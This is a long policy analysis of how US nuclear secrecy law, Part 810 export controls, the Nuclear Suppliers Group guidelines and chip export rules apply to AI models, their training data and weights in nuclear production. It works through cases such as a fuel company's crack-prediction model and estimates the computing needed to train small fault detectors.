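Under DOE's rules, anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information" is classified matter. The definitions do not mention AI models or their weights, but if a contractor trained a fault detector on secret readings from an enrichment plant, the detector's weights could easily meet that test. Someone with a copy of the detector could feed it invented readings, note which ones set off the alarm and so work out how the real machine normally runs. DOE's rules also classify a new document that restates an old secret, so a secret remains controlled when it is put in a new form.

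The argument is weaker if the model retains little about any one plant. A tool trained on records from thousands of ordinary machines and a handful of secret ones might reveal nothing about the secret ones. This would have to be tested by experiment, and DOE's procedures are poorly suited to that. A trained official compares a document with a classification guide, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. The official would need someone to try to extract secret data from the model, and a failed attempt would not rule out that a better one could succeed.

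If officials find no guidance that applies to a piece of nuclear information, they must refer it to the Office of Classification and meanwhile protect it at least as Secret Restricted Data. The office has 30 days to check whether existing guidance covers the information and 90 days to report a new decision. It may already have made a decision about weights, but an outsider could not easily find out, because DOE limits even its unclassified guides to people who need them for their work. Public law does not settle whether weights are secret, but treating them as secret is the sensible reading, because a detector can reveal so much about the machines it was trained on.

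Under that reading, a small amount of secret data could make a large model secret. DOE's rules recommend putting a document's secrets in a separate classified addendum so that the rest can stay open. A developer can sometimes do something similar by storing the changes from training on secret data in a separate file and leaving the original general-purpose model untouched. The developer still has to do that training on computers approved for such data.

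### Answers from public sources

A model may also produce secret data that it was never trained on. For example, a general-purpose model trained on the open scientific literature might correctly work out a critical detail of an enrichment process when answering a question. The Act covers "all data" on the subject, so the source of the answer makes no difference. The government argued in the *Progressive* case that a combination of public facts can be secret, and that argument also fits language models very well.

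Applying the law to a chatbot's answers is much harder. DOE's rules apply to any person who generates such information, and a person can be an individual, a company or another organisation. The rules do not settle whether the user or the developer generated the answer. If neither works for the government, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary can classify it, and must do so in writing. That procedure is workable for one laser process every few decades, but it could not handle a chatbot's daily output. The criminal offence also requires intent or a reason to believe that harm will follow. A developer who does not know what the model told a user probably has neither, but would find this hard to argue if DOE had warned it about a particular weakness.

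Such models also undermine part of Warren's reasoning. He thought Morland's article was dangerous partly because few people had the expertise to assemble it. If a widely available model can assemble the same information, the danger is greater because many more people can get it. But classification is also harder to justify, because DOE has to consider whether knowledgeable observers could readily see the information for themselves. At some point, anyone could get the information by asking a model, and classifying it would only prevent honest people from discussing it.

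### Datasets that become secret when combined

The law is clearer about datasets. DOE's rules distinguish two ways, called association and compilation, that harmless pieces of information can become secret when combined. In association, two or more particular facts reveal a secret when someone connects them. For example, a machine's serial number and a delivery date might each be harmless but together show when a secret production line started. In compilation, a large number of similar items becomes sensitive because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the collection is so complete.

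A training set closely fits the description of a compilation. Developers collect many similar records, choose the informative ones and try to fill the gaps. A trained official can classify the collection if a classification guide covers the subject. Otherwise, the head of the Office of Classification can. Officials do not mark which parts of a classified compilation are secret, because the sensitivity comes from the whole, so a developer can't simply delete the secret rows.

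It is hard to tell when a collection of unclassified records should itself be classified. Ten plants might each release unclassified maintenance records after a proper review, and a developer could then combine them into a dataset that no reviewer had seen. This hardly matters for pump data, but for the ancillary equipment of enrichment plants, a reviewer would have to consider what others had already released, ideally before the records are pooled.

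### Free speech

Secrecy News called the SILEX decision a highly unusual infringement of free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and the press, and American courts presume that prior restraint, which means forbidding publication in advance, is unconstitutional. Mark and Scher explain that the government has to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Born secrecy is hard to reconcile with that standard because it treats a whole field of knowledge as secret before anyone has shown that a particular fact is dangerous. The objection is strongest for someone like Morland, who had not promised secrecy in return for access.

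The government argues, as Warren accepted, that some information is so destructive that a court cannot wait to see what happens. It can also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision that upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. But that case did not concern a ban on publication, and Warren's reasoning depended heavily on the information being about the hydrogen bomb. Centrifuge fault records might save months for a country that already has centrifuges, which is a real harm but far short of immediate and irreparable damage.

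How much free-speech protection an AI system gets may depend on which part of it the government restricts. Mark and Scher considered a possible secrecy law for AI research, not Restricted Data. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, because people write and discuss them, but to give weights less protection, because weights are machine instructions that no human reads. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which a federal appeals court protected the readable source code of an encryption program but not the version that only a computer can use. For a model's answers, they expect courts to protect the person who uses the model to speak. The Supreme Court has not decided any of these points. In a nuclear case, an engineer charged with illegally exporting simulation software argued that code is speech, and in 2008 a federal court in Arizona let the charges stand.

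If courts follow this pattern, the government's case for secrecy would be strongest for weights trained on secret plant data. It would be hard to argue that the weights are speech, and the people who made them would usually have agreed to secrecy in order to see the data. The government's case would be weakest against a researcher who publishes a method or an analysis based on open sources. This matches He and Degtyarev's preference for leaving published algorithms unrestricted, though their reasons were practical.

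The government rarely tests these limits. A public trial over a secret may reveal more of it, so officials often prefer disciplinary measures or a quiet settlement. When prosecutors do act, they tend to use other laws. Ben-Ami Kadish, an American arrested in 2008 for passing about 150 documents to an Israeli agent, had disclosed Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage. DOE usually starts by talking to private inventors. Weston-Dawkes described a long history of officials approaching people in the private sector to say that their work needed a classification review.

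## How do export rules govern nuclear data that is not secret?

Most data from nuclear production are not secret, and Americans may share them freely with one another, but sharing them with a foreigner may require the Secretary of Energy's authorisation. The Atomic Energy Act forbids anyone under American jurisdiction to take part, even indirectly, in producing special nuclear material abroad without that authorisation. Part 810 sets out which kinds of help the Secretary has authorised in advance and which need an application. DOE last revised Part 810 thoroughly in 2015, so companies must fit AI models into definitions written mainly for drawings, manuals and advice.

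### What Part 810 covers

The Department of Energy's rule, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015), covers uranium conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, reprocessing and the production of heavy water, which some reactors use as a moderator. It does not cover mining or milling. It applies to ordinary power reactors because they produce plutonium as a by-product, according to the department's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*. At these reactors, it covers only equipment specific to nuclear plants, such as the steam generator of a pressurised water reactor, and not the turbine that the steam drives or the diesel generators.

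For each activity, Part 810 controls "technology", meaning the technical data or assistance required to develop, produce or use a plant or its specially designed equipment. Assistance includes training and consulting. Technical data include blueprints, formulae and manuals. They also include computer codes and algorithms if these could affect, even indirectly, how much special nuclear material someone makes or how they make it. The United States has controlled unpublished algorithms in this field since at least 2015, although He and Degtyarev wanted governments not to control algorithms.

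The word "use" is also broad, covering operation, maintenance and repair. The Department of Energy (DOE)'s *Guidance to the Revised Part 810 Regulation* (2016) explains that any one of these counts as use. A record of how a machine fails can therefore be controlled, just as its design can. DOE also rejects any minimum percentage below which controlled technology would be exempt. A developer therefore cannot escape the rule by mixing a few controlled records into a large harmless dataset, although DOE considers how much the technology matters to producing nuclear material.

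Public information is exempt if anyone can get it without restriction. For example, an American company may use documents in the NRC's public databases to teach a foreign customer. But the Department of Energy warns that an unpublished analysis of public information may need authorisation. The same warning could apply to a private model trained only on public documents, because its weights are an unpublished product of those documents.

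Fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish, is exempt too. A university working with a company keeps the exemption if it may publish everything, but not if the company may first remove trade secrets. Since operators treat their plant records as proprietary, many joint AI projects would lose the exemption.

Because published technology is exempt, a company may not need DOE's approval to post a reactor model publicly online, even though it would need approval to license the same model to one customer in India. The 2016 guidance exempts an academic paper before publication if its release has been "appropriately authorized", but does not specify who can give that authorization. Secrecy law would stop the release of most enrichment data. For other steps in nuclear production, the main obstacle to publication is often that companies want to keep their data proprietary.

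### General and specific authorisation

A general authorisation lets companies go ahead without applying, though they usually have to report to DOE within 30 days of starting. The most important general authorisation covers a list of approved destinations. In April 2026 the Secretary added Thailand, bringing the total to 51, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026) advised companies to update the copies of the list in their compliance manuals.

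The list has hardly grown since 2015, when it had 50 entries, but its membership has changed. A September 2025 copy of eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* no longer includes Colombia and Egypt, and it lists Mexico, once approved only for particular projects, without limits. DOE also approved the Philippines and Singapore in 2025. China and India are not on the list. DOE considers a country's record on non-proliferation, the importance of its nuclear trade with the United States, and whether the two countries have a "123 agreement", a formal agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation.

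Companies need a specific authorisation for any covered activity involving a country not on the list, unless another general authorisation applies. They also need one for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water and plutonium fuel, whatever the destination. An American company may send ordinary fuel specifications to Japan and report the transfer afterwards, but it must apply for authorisation before sending reprocessing data there.

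The applicant sends a letter to the NNSA. An official checks that it is complete and asks a DOE laboratory for a technical review. DOE then consults the Commerce and Defense Departments and the NRC, and needs the State Department's agreement. The other agencies are supposed to answer within 30 days. Meanwhile, the American embassy asks the foreign government for written non-proliferation assurances, and getting them can take any length of time. Finally, the Secretary of Energy decides whether the transfer would harm American interests.

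Two of the criteria the Secretary considers are particularly relevant to AI: how much the technology would add to what the country can already do, and whether the country could get something comparable elsewhere. Both favor approving the export of a standard fault-detection method and weigh against exporting a rare archive of failures in a reprocessing plant.

Stricter conditions apply to sensitive nuclear technology, which is unclassified, non-public information important to building or running an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plant. DOE judges importance relative to the receiving country's knowledge and facilities, so the same file could be sensitive for one country but not another. The Secretary considers whether the recipient accepts full IAEA safeguards, including the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and whether it follows Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines.

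For enrichment, the recipient must also accept the technology under conditions that prevent copying of the plant, and must not enrich uranium above 20%. The ban on copying suits machinery better than software, because a supplier can deliver a centrifuge as a sealed unit, but a customer who receives a model's weights can duplicate the file. The supplier would come closer to meeting the condition by keeping the model on its own computers and sending the customer only the model's answers. Part 810 cannot authorise the transfer of Restricted Data, so these conditions matter mostly for reprocessing and for whatever enrichment data remain unclassified.

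### Borders with other agencies' rules

The NRC's Part 110 governs exports of nuclear equipment and material. The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. If a fuel company sells a specialised fuel-making machine to a foreign customer, the NRC licenses the machine's export and DOE normally controls the knowledge of how to run it. A general-purpose sensor on the machine would come under Commerce's rules.

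Part 810 does not apply to exports that the other agencies have authorised, but it is unclear whether such an authorisation for a machine also covers a model installed on it. Under the 2016 guidance, another agency's licence "may include" related technology. Roma, Stenger and colleagues therefore advise companies with an NRC licence to confirm what it covers (*Energy Department Revises its Part 810 Guidance on Nuclear Export Controls*, 2016). A cautious exporter would name the model and its weights in the licence application.

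The two rules also differ on whether an export requires a 123 agreement. According to NRC's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, American law requires one for exporting a reactor, but not for sharing reactor technology. DOE can therefore allow design data to be sent to a country that could not yet legally receive the reactor.

### A fuel company builds a model

Suppose an American company makes ordinary uranium fuel, without plutonium, and wants to predict which pellets will crack. It trains a model on years of records from its presses and furnaces.

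If everyone on the team is an American citizen or permanent resident and the records stay in the country, the company needs no authorisation. It should still identify which records are controlled technology, because that will matter later. Customer lists and prices are not controlled. Furnace settings matched with cracked pellets probably are, because they show how to make good fuel. A single temperature reading is harder to classify, since nobody needs it to make anything. The cooling pump's records are probably outside the rule if the pump is an ordinary industrial one, but DOE's published answers apply that distinction to reactors, so a fuel company has to reason by analogy.

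Suppose the company then hires a foreign engineer. Showing the engineer controlled technology, including by giving electronic access to it, is a deemed export, which the law treats as an export to the engineer's country even if it happens within the United States. Hiring the engineer does not by itself require authorisation, so the company could assign work on general code or artificial data and withhold the real records.

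If the engineer is Canadian, access to the records is generally authorised and the company reports it. If the engineer is Indian and is not a permanent resident, the company has two options. One is a general authorisation for foreigners who work at an NRC-licensed facility, which requires the engineer to have unescorted access to the site under NRC rules and to sign a confidentiality agreement. This could suit an engineer based at the fuel plant, but an AI developer in a city office would not qualify.

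The other option is a specific authorisation. The company must describe the technology, its security arrangements and the engineer's background, including every country where the engineer has lived for more than six months. The engineer must promise never to use the technology for nuclear explosives or any military purpose. The United States does not ask the engineer's government for assurances, which removes one source of delay.

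Many AI teams include people with more than one nationality. DOE considers all of a foreigner's citizenships and foreign permanent residencies, so an engineer who is both Canadian and Indian cannot rely on Canadian citizenship alone. DOE decides such cases individually. Formally renouncing Indian citizenship would usually be enough for DOE to treat the engineer as only Canadian. The rule would not apply if the engineer became an American citizen or permanent resident.

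The company then moves its records to a rented server in Germany. Under the 2016 guidance, Part 810 covers electronic transfers, but neither the guidance nor the DOE's questions and answers mention cloud storage, encryption or AI. Germany is on the approved list, so the company can treat the move as a generally authorised export and report it. But if an Indian administrator at the data centre can read the files, the company may also have made a deemed export to India.

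The legal uncertainty is more serious if the server is in a country that is not on the list. The company could argue that storing encrypted files there transfers no technology if nobody there can read them. Commerce takes a similar view in its own rules, which generally do not treat storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the encryption and location meet certain conditions. But those rules do not determine what counts as a transfer under Part 810. Even if DOE took the same view, encryption would protect the records only in storage, because a computer normally needs them in readable form to train a model.

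The company can ask the NNSA for advice, which usually takes 30 days, but only a written interpretation from DOE's General Counsel normally binds the department. The company can avoid the question by keeping the records on an American server and restricting who can open them.

Finally, the company licenses the model to a customer abroad. The definition of technical data includes "models", but it lists them with blueprints and diagrams, so the drafters were probably not thinking of trained AI. The words "algorithms" and "computer codes" describe trained AI better. Weights that help a customer make fuel are probably technical data, and the company should assume so unless DOE advises otherwise.

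The company could send the model to a Japanese fuel maker under the general authorisation. It would report the transfer within 30 days and assure DOE in writing that the customer has agreed to restrictions on passing the model on. If the fuel maker wanted the model for a plant in China, DOE would treat this as a direct transfer to China, and the company would need a specific authorisation first.

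The company could instead keep the weights in the United States and let the customer send queries. Part 810 could still apply because it also controls assistance, even though the Commerce Department has advised in the past that using software remotely is not an export. A service that gives a foreign factory settings for its furnace is very similar to consulting, and DOE would probably treat it that way. The case for controlling a service that only sorts photographs of pellets into cracked and whole would be weaker.

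A customer may also send its own records to the United States to have a model retrained on them. DOE once had guidance on "Americanization", which held that foreign technology comes under Part 810 when someone alters or improves it in the United States. Roma and colleagues report that DOE removed the term in 2016 but told companies that practice would not necessarily change. The customer might therefore need American approval to get back a model based on its own data.

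Companies have an easier route to authorization for a reactor safety model. eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities* lets them help existing foreign reactors under IAEA safeguards operate safely, including in countries not on the list, if DOE approves the help in writing within 45 days of a notice. A system that warns of faults in reactor coolant pumps could qualify, but the pellet model could not because this route does not cover fuel plants.

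DOE could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing answers on encrypted storage, model weights and remote queries. It added answers on other subjects in 2019, and adding more would not require a new regulation.

### Penalties

Wilfully breaking the rule carries the same maximum prison terms as disclosing Restricted Data, which are ten years or life, depending on intent. The Department of Energy can also impose civil penalties under a rule that the Secretary signed in December 2022. The maximum penalty was then $112,131 and rises with inflation. A fine of that size would matter to a small AI firm but might not matter to a large reactor vendor, so prison and the loss of authorisations are probably stronger deterrents.

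DOE encourages companies to report their own violations within 30 days of discovering them, and considers such reports when it sets a penalty. The system relies heavily on companies knowing the rules, because a data transfer leaves nothing for a customs officer to inspect. Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Morgan Lewis (2018) reported that the NNSA had issued training material after criminal cases suggested that retired nuclear workers might not know their duties continued.

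### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

American controls have less effect if a buyer can get the same technology from another country. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) deals with only part of this problem. Its Article III.2 requires safeguards on exports of nuclear material and specially designed equipment to countries without nuclear weapons (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Export controls*, 2026). The article does not cover technology, such as information for designing a reactor (Tropepi, *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026).

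The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear data that is not secret. Supplier states formed the group in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear test, and it now has 48 member governments. Its first set of guidelines deals with nuclear material, equipment and technology, and its second with dual-use goods, software and related technology.

The guidelines define technology as specific information required to develop, produce or use an item on the lists. It can be technical assistance or technical data, such as diagrams, models, formulae and manuals. In 2015, DOE adapted several of Part 810's terms to match this vocabulary and added explicit references to algorithms and computer codes. The NSG defines software as a collection of programs, and programs as instructions that a computer can carry out. Model weights fit this definition poorly because they are numbers that a program uses. They fit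 better under technical data, though the drafters of that definition had documents in mind.

The guidelines have no legal force of their own, so each government puts them into its national law and decides on individual licences. The United States divides export control among DOE, the NRC and the Commerce Department, while other countries often use a single export law. States outside the group can also follow the guidelines, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires every country to have some controls.

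The NSG decides by consensus, so any member can block a change. Its members include the United States, Russia and China, which now disagree about many other issues. Members can more easily agree on a technical correction to an existing entry than on a new kind of control that might hurt one member's industry more than another's.

Governments also have to adopt a change after the group agrees on it, which can take years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) explains that it publishes changes on its website after each annual meeting but sends them to the IAEA for official publication only every three years. Each government chooses which of these publications to act on. The IAEA published the decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025 together in April 2026. A government that waited for the IAEA's publication could have taken almost three years to adopt a change agreed in 2023, and AI products may go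 through several generations in that time.

### Would adding AI data to the lists help?

He and Degtyarev want the NSG to address data used for AI, but existing controls arguably cover much of the most worrying data. Centrifuges are on the control lists, and detailed records of how a particular centrifuge runs and fails are information for operating and maintaining it. The records keep that status when a developer uses them to train a model.

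Export rules leave a gap for data about unlisted machines. It would be unreasonable to restrict records from the olive oil centrifuges in the studies that He and Degtyarev cite. Yet a model trained on data from ordinary industrial centrifuges might help operators of a secret enrichment plant detect faults. Controlling all such data would burden thousands of businesses for a small and uncertain benefit.

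The lists also work best with things that officials can measure. In 2025 the NSG lowered the range of outlet temperatures at which turboexpanders, machines that cool gas, are controlled, and added helium to the gases covered. An exporter can check both on a specification sheet. "AI data" has no comparable property, and the number of records is a poor guide to their value.

A better change would be to add a short note to the definition of technical data. The note could state that training data about a listed item are technical data, and that model weights are too if they reveal how the item works. Adopting the note would still require consensus, but it would not change the lists, and it would give licensing officers in different countries a common definition to start from.

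A broad control on AI data would also have to overcome an old political dispute. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses*, describe how the Nuclear Suppliers Group presents itself as enabling peaceful trade, while developing states have criticised its role. The control would give those states a new grievance, especially if it kept a country new to nuclear power from getting the failure records it needs to run its plants safely. A narrow note about items already on the control lists would be easier to defend.

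The NSG's public statements show no sign that such a change is close. The chair's statement from the July 2025 annual meeting, reproduced by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation as *Chair’s Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), does not mention AI. Neither does Tropepi's statement or the NSG's own presentation at the NPT review conference in May 2026. This fits what Rosatom's head of export control told He and Degtyarev in 2023. Governments may have discussed AI in the group's closed meetings, but these statements do not announce any agreement.

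Other international bodies have discussed the subject more openly. The G7 Nuclear Safety and Security Group (2025) welcomed an analysis of AI by research institutes, the Canadian nuclear regulator and an Italian ministry. By contrast, the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* finds that governments' discussions under the NPT have focused overwhelmingly on military uses of new technologies, such as AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Nuclear production has received less attention.

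He and Degtyarev also propose an industry advisory board for the NSG, which would help fill a gap in the group's knowledge. The NSG already has one body of technical experts and another for licensing and enforcement, but both work for governments. It also meets nuclear companies at occasional workshops, and held the fourth in April 2024. AI developers on the board could explain what a model's weights might reveal, or whether a cloud provider can read its customers' data.

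Members of a permanent board would have an interest in keeping their products off the lists, and governments might be reluctant to discuss weaknesses in their controls in front of foreign companies. Governments would also have to agree on which firms to include, and Russia and China would be unlikely to accept a board made up of American firms. The workshops are an easier place to start because the NSG already holds them and would only need to invite AI developers along with the nuclear companies.

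## Can governments keep computing hardware out of nuclear programmes?

Hardware looks easier to control than data because it has to be shipped, whereas a file of plant readings can leave a country by email. The United States has tried for decades to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons laboratories, and its restrictions on AI chips grew out of that effort. These restrictions can slow down a programme that needs hundreds or thousands of chips, but they barely affect work on a specialised model for a pump or a centrifuge, which needs very little computing.

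### Supercomputers and the Russian laboratories

Weapons designers use large computers to simulate what happens inside a nuclear explosion. Simulation became more important to them in 1996, when the nuclear powers signed a treaty banning test explosions. That summer Russia asked for American computers for its weapons laboratories. *Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, describes talks about unclassified joint projects that would not improve Russian weapons. But a laboratory could also use a computer bought for such a project to run bomb calculations. GAO told Congress in 1997 that the US government had returned several licence applications without deciding them.

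American rules rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996, companies could export most machines of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence. In 50 countries that worried American officials, including China, Russia, India and Israel, civilian customers could buy machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but military customers faced a lower limit. Iran, Iraq and Libya could buy essentially nothing.

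Exporters had to judge whether a customer was civilian, and some judged wrongly or didn't try. Unlicensed computers went to Russia and China, and GAO (1998) counted 17 sent illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress responded by requiring companies to notify the Commerce Department before exporting such machines to countries of concern, so that officials could check the buyer. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* examined 938 of these proposed exports.

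The limits had a weak basis. GAO found that the government had not worked out how much computing power foreign militaries needed for most purposes. The exception was nuclear weapons, for which DOE completed a study in June 1998. The limits also had to keep rising because ordinary computers kept getting faster. In August 2000 the President raised the limit for countries like Russia and China to 28,000 MTOPS, and GAO reported concern about whether the controls still worked. A customer who could not buy one large machine could also use a cluster, since easily available workstations or personal computers can together serve as a supercomputer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

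### The Chinese supercomputing centres

The United States also restricts exports to particular customers through the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that generally need an American licence to buy certain goods. The list began as a measure against weapons of mass destruction. In February 2015 the Commerce Department added China's National University of Defense Technology and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The university had used American processors and circuit boards to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) justifies the listing by stating that the machines "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities", but offers no evidence. Officials could still approve sales to the four institutions case by case.

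The department gave no advance notice, partly because a warning would let buyers stockpile goods or set up new names and addresses. Even so, according to *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), the university went on buying under another name and from four addresses that were not on the list. A list of names can also affect the wrong company. The 2015 rule removed a German firm, SATCO GmbH, from the list after an unrelated company with the same name complained that the listing was harming it.

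In April 2021 the department added supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou to the Entity List, along with three Chinese chip designers. This time officials would normally refuse a licence. The nuclear connection was looser than in 2015. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021), the Bureau of Industry and Security accuses the seven of supporting China's military, its modernisation "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programmes, without specifying which organisation did what. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *US limits exports to Chinese supercomputing entities*, officials reasoned that supercomputers are vital to perhaps almost all modern weapons. That is probably true, but it would justify listing any large computing centre with military customers.

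### Item, end use and buyer

An exporter of computer hardware has to check what the item is, who the customer is and what the customer will do with it, because any of these can make a licence necessary.

The limit on items now applies mainly to AI chips. Officials rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000. A laboratory can measure TPP without relying on the customer's honesty. But a limit high enough to allow ordinary business also exempts every office computer.

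The end-use rule applies to computers of any performance, even laptops. A company may not knowingly export anything under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction for a prohibited use without a licence. Prohibited uses include nuclear explosive work and, in many countries, isotope separation and reprocessing, so this rule is the most relevant to nuclear production. Its weakness is that it depends on what the exporter knows, and a purchasing agent for a secret enrichment plant will tell the seller that the computers are for a university or a bank.

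Listing a buyer means the seller does not have to guess, and the listing can cover every American item, however small. Listing works only against organisations that officials have already identified, and the department has to keep adding names as buyers change theirs. In March 2025 it added 80 names at once, from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Africa, Iran, Taiwan and elsewhere, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

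### Renting a computer abroad

All three checks depend on someone shipping a machine. A customer who rents computing over the internet receives only results. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to the department's advice, first given in 2009, that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to its export rules. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia. A separate rule forbids Americans from knowingly supporting nuclear explosive work abroad, even if they export nothing, but a cloud provider often does not know what its customers are calculating.

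The department narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists more effective weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of advanced AI, but it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

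A "large amount" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 571 chips at 21,000 TPP each, so a customer can still rent several hundred powerful chips without triggering this rule. Morrison Foerster says the department adds up the computing at linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading one customer's work over several sites in the same network. The provider still has to find out who owns the customer. Computer makers had a similar duty in the 1990s, but they had a delivery address to check.

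### Chip rules tightened, withdrawn and relaxed

The United States began restricting exports of the most powerful AI chips to China in 2022. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and set quotas for most countries outside a group of 18 allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

The United States then relaxed the limits on China. Until January 2026, officials would normally refuse to license the export of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models. Under a rule published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, they began to consider applications case by case for the H200 and other chips below both 21,000 TPP and a set memory speed. The exporter must show that American customers will not face shortages, and it may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as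 it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment. The customer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and the exporter must list remote users connected with countries such as Iran and North Korea.

The department expected about 100 extra applications a year, but these covered a very large number of chips. EconoTimes (2026) describes congressional records showing that the department approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) reports that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

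Very few of these chips arrived at first. The records mark the approvals as "Approved, not shipped", and in July *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible. By then China was also restricting the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that the Chinese government was approving imports case by case, beginning with the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each was understood to have American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

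At the start of December 2026, an American company could apply to sell an H200 to China, but Nvidia was not shipping any. The November rule also required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them. Most of these changes reflected competition with China, the interests of chip makers and the wider military uses of AI, and had little to do with nuclear programmes.

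### One minute on one chip

Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a neural network with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × data points × passes through the data

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model. For each data point, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to correct the parameters.

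Suppose an enrichment plant trains a fault detector with one million parameters on ten million sensor readings, going through the data 100 times. That takes 6 × 10^6 × 10^7 × 10^2 = 6 × 10^15 operations. A chip that performs 10^14 operations a second would finish in 60 seconds, and a desktop computer a hundred times slower would take an hour and 40 minutes. The EU sets its threshold for the largest general-purpose models at 10^25 operations, about 1.7 billion times as many, which would take the chip about 3,200 years.

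The formula is rough. Chips rarely reach their rated speed, developers train many versions of a model before choosing one, and image models use each parameter many times per picture. But even if these omissions together made the estimate ten thousand times too low, one chip could still finish in a week.

Limits on chips therefore cannot keep specialised models of this kind out of a nuclear plant. The old limits on supercomputers could not have done so either. In August 2000, a civilian customer in China could buy a computer rated at 28,000 MTOPS without a licence, and that computer would in theory have trained the same fault detector in two and a half days. Of the two controls that He and Degtyarev propose, only the one on data would matter much for these models. The rules on end use and named buyers can still make it a crime to supply the chip. That may deter an honest company, but a plant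 that needs only one chip can buy it second-hand.

### Where large computers still matter

The computing work needed for a large physics simulation rises steeply with the detail required. A simulation divides an object into small cells and calculates what happens in each at successive moments. Making the cells half as wide in three dimensions gives eight times as many of them, and the time steps usually have to be half as long, so the computer does 16 times the work. Ten times finer detail takes about 10,000 times the work. A government that denies another country large computers can therefore limit how closely that country's simulations match reality.

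Limits on computing hardware matter most to a state that already has nuclear weapons and wants to maintain or improve them without testing, as Russia did in 1996. The United States designed its first bombs with desk calculators and punched-card machines, so a state building a simple first bomb does not need a supercomputer. AI chips are also an imperfect substitute for the computers that physicists use, because they get much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic and many simulations need higher precision.

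Even a small model can need a lot of computing if its training data has to be simulated. If a plant had no records and ran a separate one-hour simulation for each of ten million training examples, one computer would need about 1,140 years to make the data, and a thousand computers would need more than a year. Few projects would do this. NRC staff used 3,000 short simulator runs to train a model to recognise pump faults, and a single run can yield many readings. Still, a limit on computing has some effect on a secret programme that has to simulate its data because it cannot get real data.

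Training a general-purpose model also takes large computers. A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second that achieves 40% of that in practice would need about 800 years to perform 10^25 operations, so finishing in 100 days would take some 2,900 chips. A customer who rented just under the limit of the November rule would need more than a year. Controls on hardware can therefore affect who trains the largest models and how soon.

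Hardware controls have less effect on who uses a large AI model than on who trains one, because a weapons programme that can download a capable model does not need the cluster that trained it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to produce each word or piece of a word. An answer of 1,000 such pieces therefore takes 2 × 10^14 operations, or two seconds on the slower chip in the fault-detector example, although holding a model that size in memory may take several chips.

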